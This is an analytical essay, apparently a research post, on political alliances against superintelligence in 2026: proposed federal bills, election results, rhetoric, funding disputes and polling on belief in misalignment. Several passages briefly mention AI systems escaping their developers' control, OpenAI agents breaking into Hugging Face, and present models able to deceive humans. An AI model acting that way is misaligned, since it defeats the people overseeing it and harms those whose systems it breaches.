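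Refusing the first offer brought a better one. On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, announced in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would override state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) but explicitly spare those on child safety. ARI responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

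### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill combined outside checks on advanced AI with preemption.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only after persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Companies could pay the evaluators who checked their models, and the evaluators would not need a licence.

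Safety advocates attacked the draft at once. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft required the court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but not the harm from leaving the model in use. State legislatures and courts would also lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

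Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act's rules for company security and for models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cimino also said the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that companies circulate bills to show what they are asking for, and that Anthropic therefore seemed willing to accept a weak law.

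Unions, child-safety groups and Bannon seem to have made no widely reported comment on the draft. The safety advocates refused the bargain first, so the draft is a poor test of Leicht's claim that the others would refuse such a bargain.

Leicht worries that the allies will keep safety advocates from making a deal, but the draft does point to a danger that this argument leaves out. A company could win over the allies with exemptions and leave the safety advocates to fight alone. The draft spared state laws on child safety and civil rights but overrode laws on extreme risks, so it took little from most of the allies and a lot from people worried about misalignment. Blackburn had nearly accepted the moratorium in 2025 because of similar exemptions.

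### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, instead offered the industry almost nothing in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, published on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

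The sponsors had to define what they were banning, a step that had caused trouble for earlier alliances. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban on systems that only match humans would go well beyond superintelligence in the usual sense. Depending on how regulators read "broad range", it might cover products already on sale. The bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans, which some present models have. A supporter who wanted to stop only a future superintelligence could be as surprised as many supporters of Prohibition were when the Volstead Act banned beer.

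Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thought "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the industry's current course. Steinhauser said the sponsors "deserve credit" but wanted "a more measured approach". So the bill divided even people whose main concern is the danger of advanced AI. It was also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

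Bannon does not seem to have taken a public position on the bill. A week earlier, he had told the Pro-Human Assembly that he would rather have Trump act than wait for Congress. In May he had joined more than 60 Trump allies, including Steinhauser and the activist Amy Kremer, in a letter asking the president to have AI vetted before release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The Sanders–Casar bill would also require government approval before release, so Bannon and Sanders wanted a similar check but disagreed about who should impose it. SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* describes Casar as betting that Democrats can win by running against AI companies, and Bannon that Republicans can do so through the president.

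Executive action would let Bannon avoid the bargaining that a bill requires, because only Trump has to agree. But it would also make the rest of the alliance much less useful, because Democrats in Congress can vote for a bill but have little influence over what Trump signs. In 2025 Bannon had worked through the Senate, where persuading one or two members could stop the moratorium, but he would have needed many more to pass a law.

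### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Residents with different complaints could vote the same way without agreeing on an energy policy.

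The Democratic wave probably explains little of the result on data centres. In September's New York Times and Siena College poll, 75 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans were opposed. At those rates, an electorate split evenly between the two parties, with no independents, would be 61 percent opposed, and raising the Democratic share to 60 percent would increase opposition only to about 64 percent. A bigger reason for caution is that the 41 places may not be typical, because these measures probably reached the ballot where residents had already organised against a project.

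The Democratic wave makes the results for candidates much harder to interpret. Most of the Republicans whom the Anthropic-funded campaign network supported lost, but many Republicans lost that day for other reasons, so these losses may not mean that supporting AI safety does little for a Republican. The network's successful Democrats might also have won without its help. A fair test would compare the candidates it backed with others from the same party in similar districts. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

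All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so a party wave doesn't affect who wins. Leicht discusses the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where a $19 million effort to elect Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety, failed. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. But an industry group was spending heavily against Bores, so we can't tell from this race how a safety candidate would do without that opposition.

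In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though state laws would still differ. From January, Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, but an ordinary bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature. Democrats may have to offer preemption to get those votes or his signature, which would bring back the disagreement over the Great American AI Act.

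The ballot measures themselves would affect superintelligence only if they reduced the computing power available to train it. A company refused by 40 of 100 suitable towns can still choose from the other 60. Many data centres are also used much of the time to run existing models for customers, so blocking one might not delay the next model. Enough refusals could make sites scarce and slow every company down, which MIRI would welcome. But they could also push construction abroad, where American inspectors would have less power. A company can also meet many of the residents' objections by paying for its own electricity and using less water, and then train any model it likes there.

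## Wide support or an exact message

Most people who voted against data centres in November 2026 were not thinking about superintelligence. Some safety advocates would join their campaigns and talk about electricity bills, while others would rather explain misalignment, even to a much smaller audience.

### The case for breadth

In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, in a city where protests are common. The article cites a 2025 survey by Seismic in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but few people will spend a day protesting about the worry they rank lowest.

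Alexander McCoy, who then led the left-wing half of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the laws. Safety advocates can't outspend the industry, so they need people whose support politicians are afraid to lose, such as parents, workers and the neighbours of data centres. Teaching most voters the misalignment argument might take a decade, and many advocates expect superintelligence sooner.

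McCoy describes job losses and surveillance as "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires gathering power, and thinks people who fear extinction are concerned with the same underlying problem. MIRI would reject that view, since it doesn't think ownership is the problem. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now and worries mainly about extinction, made the more modest claim to Transformer that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination".

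Those who favor wide support can also point out that a law works the same way whatever its backers believe. If a treaty limits how many advanced chips a company may run together, it stops a dangerous training run whether the senators who ratified it feared extinction or unemployment.

An exact message also doesn't always have the intended effect. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned a wide readership about the danger, but it also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, as some people who understood the warning decided that they should build superintelligent AI themselves.

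### The case for exactness

Supporters' beliefs affect which law passes, even if they may not change how it works. Many Americans who campaigned against nuclear tests around 1960 were worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk. The test ban treaty of 1963 dealt with fallout by allowing tests only underground. This gave the campaigners much of what they had asked for, but both superpowers went on testing underground for decades and the arms race continued.

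People who want an exact message think something similar would happen with AI, because the measures they consider necessary are drastic. In an online discussion of such alliances, one safety advocate gave as examples a rule barring private individuals from owning more than eight AI chips and a pause negotiated with China. A legislator who mainly wants to protect children from chatbots needs neither measure, and both would seem absurdly expensive to anyone who didn't think the alternative might be extinction.

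Keeping such a rule would be hard too. It would cost money every year, and if it worked, there would be no visible result. A senator who had voted for the rule to save jobs might stop supporting it once the government found a way to compensate workers. Officials would also have to interpret the rule. If a company said its new training method fell outside the limit, an official who didn't know the limit's purpose could hardly judge whether an exemption would be dangerous.

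The same advocate thought the main obstacle was that people who hear about superintelligence picture a more competent chatbot rather than a system that automates science and outmanoeuvres its adversaries. Even employees of AI companies tend to go back to picturing a chatbot. A campaign about deepfakes or cheating at school encourages that picture. Anton Leicht, who thinks the alliance can block laws but not pass them, worries that a badly run popular movement would waste the experts' credibility.

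But the advocate of exactness conceded that a big coalition would make sense if there were a politically feasible policy that would greatly reduce the danger. The dispute about the message is therefore partly about policy. Congress might pass laws on audits, chip export controls or vetting before release even if most voters don't understand misalignment. If those measures would be enough, a broad coalition is the better choice. If only a worldwide halt would be enough, as MIRI believes, somebody in power has to understand why, or the halt will be bargained down to something weaker.

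Even a halt would not require everyone to understand the argument for it. Negotiators, inspectors and the legislators who draft exemptions would need to know it well, but most voters would only have to avoid punishing them for acting on it. An exact message is therefore more practical than it first seems, though it is unclear who would elect such people.

### Many allies and one demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have refused to simplify their message by opposing AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons, as some supporters have urged. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they say they want as large a coalition as possible, whose members may hold any view on AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars or AI in schools. They encourage people who care about those issues to work on them separately, because "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity".

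Their coalition would thus unite a wide range of people behind a narrow demand. The Statement on Superintelligence fits this well. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes many other demands, so it doesn't fit, although MIRI's chief executive endorsed it. Someone who wants superintelligence banned but sees nothing wrong with AI companies forming monopolies can sign the Statement but not the Declaration.

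Allies usually expect something in return. A teachers' union that lends its members to a campaign against superintelligence may want help with rules on chatbots in schools, but Yudkowsky and Soares wish it well without offering help. Safety groups could perhaps help the union in a separate campaign. But Congress often combines unrelated measures in one bill, so the allies might not be able to keep the two issues separate.

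Allies who share a single demand also have to decide how to talk about it. Two people can call for the same ban and give the public very different ideas of what they want to ban.

### "Algorithmic immigrants"

On 9 September 2026, shortly before Donald Trump spoke to a Republican convention in Dallas, Joe Allen, a former transhumanism editor of Steve Bannon's *War Room*, debated Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale across town. Allen called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said they had "already broken out and invaded other companies" (Smith, 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). He was referring to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

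Novak (2026), in *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’*, counts five uses of the phrase that evening. Allen compared a data centre to a mosque that the neighbours don't want, because the people inside "don't want the same future I do". He also compared AI that watches workers to "some Han Chinese in a Tibetan kitchen". Judging by the applause, the audience was evenly split at first but favoured Allen by the end.

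Parts of the misalignment argument survive in the phrase, as the table shows.

| Part of the argument | In "algorithmic immigrants" |
|---|---|
| The system pursues goals that people around it don't share | Survives |
| It can spread beyond its makers' control | Survives |
| It is far more capable than any human | Mostly lost, since immigrants are human |
| Training gave it goals its makers didn't intend | Lost, since immigrants bring their values from elsewhere |
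| It is dangerous whoever builds it | Reversed, since the objection is to foreigners |

The last two rows matter most for policy. If the problem with AI is that it is foreign, training an AI in American values would seem to solve it, and several companies would gladly sell one. People who worry about immigration often ask newcomers to assimilate, and a chatbot that talks like a churchgoing Texan would seem fully assimilated, whatever its goals. Border controls are also the wrong remedy for systems that American companies build in Virginia and Texas.

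Geoffrey Miller had compared superintelligent systems to immigrants a year earlier. But he first explained that developers can't understand or control such systems, and ended by calling for a global ban, so the audience heard the reasoning that the comparison leaves out. Allen was less likely to explain that reasoning because he doesn't fully believe it. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that he was never convinced AI would bring collective ruin. He thought the warnings could be the basis of a social movement even if they were exaggerated.

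The phrase might repel many people whom the alliance needs, most obviously immigrants and Muslims. The Catholic Church, which even the sceptic dr_s considered a reliable ally, defends migrants, and many trade unions have large numbers of immigrant members. Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, including some who might otherwise speak out about what they have seen. Chinese officials would have to sign any treaty. The comparison can also lead listeners who think fears about immigrants are exaggerated to conclude the same about fears of AI. Nobody seems to have measured how many people the phrase attracts or drives away.

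In October Humans First, by then a conservative group, published an "America First AI Policy" platform that called for chip export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Allen had already left the group, so the platform was not simply his idea. Visa restrictions might slow American laboratories by keeping out foreign researchers, or might send those researchers to laboratories elsewhere. Either way, a progressive who wanted to campaign with Humans First now had to overlook its immigration policy, the kind of packaging Yudkowsky and Soares warned about.

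### Calling the developers evil

In his talk, Miller also proposed a campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build superintelligence. He wanted people to treat developers as traitors to the nation, apostates to the faith and threats to children. He had raised the idea of stigma before he took it to conservatives, arguing in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) that public anger could grow into a worldwide movement that stigmatised AI researchers, companies and their funders.

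Miller thinks stigma would work faster than law. Campaigners can't take away a researcher's salary or shares, but friends and colleagues can stop admiring them without waiting for an election or a treaty. When someone suggested boycotting the companies instead, Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly give up Gmail or Windows. He added that stigma is not violence.

Kaj Sotala objected that the talk would turn its audience against safety researchers. Another commenter made this objection more precise by pointing to Miller's call to stigmatise everyone "associated with" building superintelligence, which could include people who make self-driving cars and even people trying to stop the project from inside. The commenter accepted a stigma only for those *responsible* for building it. Miller largely agreed and said that narrow AI was fine. This distinction is reasonable,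 but an angry crowd may not keep to it.

The alliance has particular reason to be careful here, because insiders have been some of its best witnesses. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped make the danger front-page news, and employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence. An engineer who expects to be called a traitor may keep quiet. But shame may also be one reason engineers resign, which Miller could reasonably count as a success.

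Sotala's other objection was that Miller had described AI as a liberal project, which invited liberals to defend it. They might even use AI against conservatives in the ways Miller had described. Miller answered that advocates should give each audience reasons it cares about, such as the dignity of work for conservatives and inequality for liberals. Sotala didn't object to this, but thought Miller could have done it without insults, by telling conservatives that even liberals were worried about people falling for chatbots and that the two sides agreed on this issue.

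So far the left has not taken the opposite side. A year after the talk, most Democrats still put safety before innovation, and Bernie Sanders was leading the campaign for a ban. But this only weakly tests Sotala's prediction, because few liberals heard the talk. If Republican leaders had adopted Miller's language, liberals would have had more reason to react.

A harsher moral tone could also encourage violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old after a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house. According to Transformer, he had written about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with Sherman, its new director of public engagement, over a remark about burning down the laboratories. He said he regretted the remark. Breadth can't be blamed for either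 case, since both men were worried about extinction. The article argues that a broad movement would give desperate people something better to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have involved little violence against oil executives.

### Who paid for Humans First

When allies support a policy for different reasons, an opponent can pick the least popular reason and call it the real one. In 2026, critics on the right accused Humans First of being a front for left-wing money and for the effective altruism movement.

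Part of the accusation is true. Allen says he began discussing a new group with leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 two CAIS staff members, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS gave it a start-up loan. Transformer reports that the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which has its roots in effective altruism, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, backs Coefficient Giving, so his link to Humans First is real but indirect. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

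CAIS also looked for a conservative leader, and its staff asked Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI for names. He recommended Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party organiser who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Kremer led the right-wing half of the new group and McCoy led the left-wing half.

Humans First launched publicly in March. Half an hour into a town hall in a New York church, David Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. He was promoting an article by Jordan Schachtel, whose newsletter, The Dossier, also published *Astroturf and EA Dollars* ("astroturf" means a fake grassroots campaign). The Dossier complained that the group's website didn't mention its founders from CAIS. Humans First did not advertise the connection, but when Spitfire News asked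 about money at the New York meeting, an organiser said that CAIS had incubated the group.

There is much less evidence for the charge of censorship. Schachtel cites the group's founders, their employer's grants and the staff who appeared on its Instagram account, but none of this shows that Humans First wants to control political speech. The group did support a Florida bill that would have required a parent's permission for a child to open a companion chatbot account. Schachtel concedes that the scepticism of Bannon and Glenn Beck may be genuine, and says the organisers "harvested" views they had not created, which fairly describes how many alliances begin.

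Other accusers cited large spending totals or Humans First's associations. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) repeated an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years. That figure covers the whole movement's grants, lobbying and political spending, and doesn't show how much reached Humans First. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* pointed to Humans First staff who had worked for climate campaigns and for Kamala Harris, and to the group's use of Action Network, an organising platform for progressives. These details suggest where some of the staff came from, but don't show who was paying them.

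In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) drew on a Fox News report that Green Party members had organised some of Humans First's protests. The organisation had invited local groups to sign up, and unsurprisingly some were left-wing. Their presence shows that the left also dislikes data centres, but it is not evidence about funding.

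Claims about opponents of data centres in general have been even weaker. Berger's *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers* reports that Fox News apologised for a suggestion that people fighting a project in Utah had Chinese backing, and said it knew of no evidence for the claim. One accuser admitted in *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* that this part of the case rested "more on motive plus mechanism than on signed confessions".

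Several of the accusers had a stake in the outcome. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, and the Innovation Council, whose posts Curtis used, exists to promote Trump's AI plans. The investor Marc Andreessen called the Action Network finding "concerning", and his firm backs Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make the incorporation papers false. The industry also discloses more in one respect. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* notes that Leading the Future names all its donors, while its chief opponent on the safety side takes money through a nonprofit that conceals its donors. But Leading the Future also funds a group that probably has secret donors.

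Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that the group was already separate from CAIS when she joined. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. She later told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. All this may be true. CAIS could have backed her because it feared extinction, and she could have accepted because she feared for children, without either deceiving the other. But by the summer the group had not repaid the loan. Kremer would not say how large it was, and Humans First did not answer a question about other funders. Disclosing the loan's size and any other funders would have been the simplest way to answer its critics.

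The accusations seem to have changed the group. In April, a month after the New York meeting, it announced that it was now a conservative organisation with Kremer as chair, and began turning its left-wing half into a separate body. Kremer said that the left and the right talk and organise too differently to share one group. According to Transformer, the criticism also played a significant part, because some of the critics had influence with Trump. Allen left over the split because he had wanted a nonpartisan movement. McCoy has also left. Nobody is reported to have left because of the funding itself.

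As a nonpartisan group, Humans First had good reason to employ Democrats. But once it called itself conservative, Berrien could present those same employees as proof that it was fake.

Some on the left suspect AI safety groups of being too close to AI companies. Spitfire News recounts an earlier charge that CAIS and similar groups are a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies, which CAIS disputed. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take over. The same network of donors and researchers can therefore look left-wing to conservatives and corporate to the left.

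By September the Trump administration had taken up the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Some people feared that such attacks would destroy the emerging agreement on AI rules, though public hostility to AI seemed to grow meanwhile.

Many of the protesters had no opinion about any of this. At a Humans First protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July, the local organiser Renee Spaziani told Transformer that she had only just learned from a journalist about Kremer's part in January 6. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said. News of a loan from CAIS would probably not have put her off, but if the company had cancelled the data centre, she would have got what she wanted.

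## Whether allies come to believe the misalignment argument

A resident who joins a campaign over electricity bills may hear the misalignment argument from other campaigners and come to believe it. If this happened often, safety advocates could worry less about allies leaving, because an ally who lost one reason would still have another. Polls and public statements by allies' leaders give some idea of how often it happens.

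### What people mean when they say AI could destroy humanity

At first sight, most Americans already believe something like the misalignment argument. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted online by Public First from 13 to 15 September 2026, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. Among both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's voters, 17 percent thought it almost certain, though 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

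Public First ran its survey in an unusual week, starting the day after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared and the day before Trump called the danger a hoax. But people were still worried at the end of the month. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". This is easier to agree with than Politico's wording, since a person can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely.

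Neither question specified how the end would come about. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates two routes. In one, people cause the disaster by accident or on purpose, for example by using AI to design a lethal pathogen. In the other, an AI system adopts goals that conflict with human survival. Only the second is misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of it. So someone who expects terrorists to misuse AI could truthfully answer "almost certain" and have no objection to a superintelligence in responsible hands.

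When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Even if everyone in the second group was among the 73 percent worried about survival, at least 40 percent of Americans had that worry but did not choose autonomous AI as their greater concern.

A forced-choice question doesn't show how many people fear both options. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That worry is closer to misalignment, although it would also cover an agent that emptied bank accounts.

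People mention loss of control less often when they answer in their own words. In a June 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57 percent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group for their main reason, the most common answer, at 27 percent, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Another 17 percent gave answers about control. They make up about 10 percent of all adults, and some of them meant something else by control. Pew's example is a man who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a complaint about governments. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 Americans listed their fears. Job losses came up 144 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times, so at most 15 percent of respondents mentioned it.

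Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all things that people do with AI. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh, but participants read an explanation of it that was about advertising and video recommendations, not a system that resists being switched off.

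All three surveys came before the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, so more people may now think of rogue AI first. But people's lack of knowledge is only part of the reason for the ambiguity. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert called "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" a more pressing current risk than an evil AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put Politico's result in the same headline as the industry's "corruption", so a reader could easily take the two as a single complaint about companies.

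The wording of a question also affects how many people say they are afraid. YouGov found that people were more likely to say they worried about human extinction when the question named a possible cause, even though extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. In a more general survey, YouGov asked whether a technology would end the human race, and only 41 percent were concerned. AI is a technology, so this number should seemingly be at least as high as Quinnipiac's 73 percent. The two surveys differed in wording and date, but a gap that large suggests that many people have no settled opinion.

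### Whether conservatives have changed their minds

Polls repeated over time are more useful than a single poll for telling whether the alliance has persuaded anyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

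In those three years AI became far more capable, evangelical leaders signed two declarations, and Steve Bannon's programme repeatedly warned its audience about the technology. None of this seems to have raised conservatives' overall concern. Some may have become more worried while others followed Trump and became less worried, which would leave overall concern unchanged. But if the alliance had been converting many conservatives, overall concern should have risen at least a little.

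YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in the week after Trump's posts, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. So the identical 17 percent in Politico's poll makes the parties look more alike than they are.

Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom rank AI among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Most of them, 25 percent of all voters, did not put AI among their two most important issues, which leaves about 2 percent who did. Since 6 percent of all voters put AI in their top two, about two-thirds of that group did not think it was likely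 to cause extinction. Safety advocates who accepted only allies who shared their fear would turn away most of the voters who rank AI as a top issue.

Pollsters could better identify people who believe the misalignment argument by asking whether superintelligence would be safe if a company or country the respondent trusted built it. In the closest question so far, cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60 percent wanted America to slow down to make AI safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". People who believe the misalignment argument might give that answer, but so might people who fear losing their jobs to American AI.

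### What the leaders say now

Bannon's language has changed little. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 he called AI "a bottomless pit", and a year later, at the Pro-Human Assembly, he spoke of "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside". There he endorsed Bernie Sanders's warning about losing control, but also complained that AI executives expected the public to pay for "potential bailouts when they come", as Shepard and Birnbaum report.

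He therefore still complains about oligarchs and also cites loss of control. Loss of control may not be a new reason for him, since he signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. His demands don't show whether he has come to believe the misalignment argument. He wanted Trump to slow AI development, but has since talked mostly about keeping chips from China, which he would want even if he didn't believe it.

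Sanders has changed more. In October 2025 his committee staff warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In an interview that July, he had mentioned losing control of AI only as a fear that experts had described to him. By September 2026 he was saying himself that an AI more intelligent than humans would escape human control, though he still cited scientists for the claim that such an AI could exist. He had also proposed a treaty with China, despite the political risk, and the danger of losing control was his only reason to want one. Politicians often borrow an ally's argument when doing so carries no political risk, so the treaty proposal is better evidence of belief than a speech.

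Sanders has also kept his older reasons, including his complaint about the power of billionaires. His bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the misalignment argument supports a ban only until someone learns to control superintelligence. A permanent ban makes more sense for someone who also worries about what a controllable superintelligence would do to workers. Yet he welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down as "a start". A politician who cared only about corporate power might have dismissed them as public relations.

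The Vatican has mentioned existential risk from AI without making it central. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, says in a passage about autonomous weapons that some researchers see such a risk. Elsewhere it warns against putting a human creation in the place of God. The theme of Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical was safeguarding the human person, so human dignity remained the Church's main concern. That may be good for the alliance, because a belief in human dignity doesn't depend on a forecast about AI.

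These are three unusually prominent cases. They suggest that leaders can add the misalignment argument to their reasons, as Sanders did, but none of these leaders replaced an earlier reason with it.

### Teaching allies the argument

It matters a lot whether allies add the misalignment argument to their own reason or replace that reason with it. The earlier example, with 25 steady senators and two less certain blocs of 20, shows why. Suppose each bloc's own reason has an 80 percent chance of surviving, the misalignment argument has an 80 percent chance of staying convincing, and these chances are independent. A bloc stays if at least one of its reasons survives.

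| What the two blocs believe | Chance of being able to pass a bill | Chance of being able to block one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each has only its own reason | 64% | 96% |
| Both have only the misalignment argument | 80% | 80% |
| Each has its own reason and the argument | 93% | 99% |

If both blocs replace their own reasons with the misalignment argument, both will leave the alliance once a company convinces them that it can control superintelligence. If they keep their own reasons and add the argument, the alliance gets better at both passing and blocking legislation. Safety advocates may therefore weaken their own alliance when they persuade a pastor to replace a worry about idolatry with one they consider better. Adding the argument would help less if one event could discredit both reasons, such as a trusted president dismissing every worry about AI.

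Many people already seem able to hold both kinds of reason. AP reported in October that about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If both figures are 80 percent, at least 60 percent of adults gave both answers.

There is much less evidence that teaching works. In the study that Travis M. describes, people who said they knew more about AI were no more worried about it than others. Knowing how to use a chatbot is different from understanding misalignment, but the result suggests that general education about AI may not make people more concerned.

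Public lectures also attract people who are already convinced. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event. Before it began, the median listener put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at between 40 and 60 percent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. The response of such an audience is a poor guide to how a union branch or a congregation would respond to the same talk.

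The conservatives who changed their minds about prisons did so over years and mostly through people they already trusted. That suggests teaching the misalignment argument to pastors and union officials, who can then explain it in their own words, but this would be slow. Some religious allies might also leave, because an ally who studies the safety movement closely will learn that part of it would welcome a superintelligence under human control.

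### Choosing members and demands

Recruiting is a faster way to reduce the alliance's dependence on one reason, but only if the new members would leave for different reasons than the existing ones. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, argues in its article *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". If Marshall is right, cheaper electricity would end some people's opposition to data centres without reassuring anybody who fears extinction, and a breakthrough in controlling AI would do the reverse.

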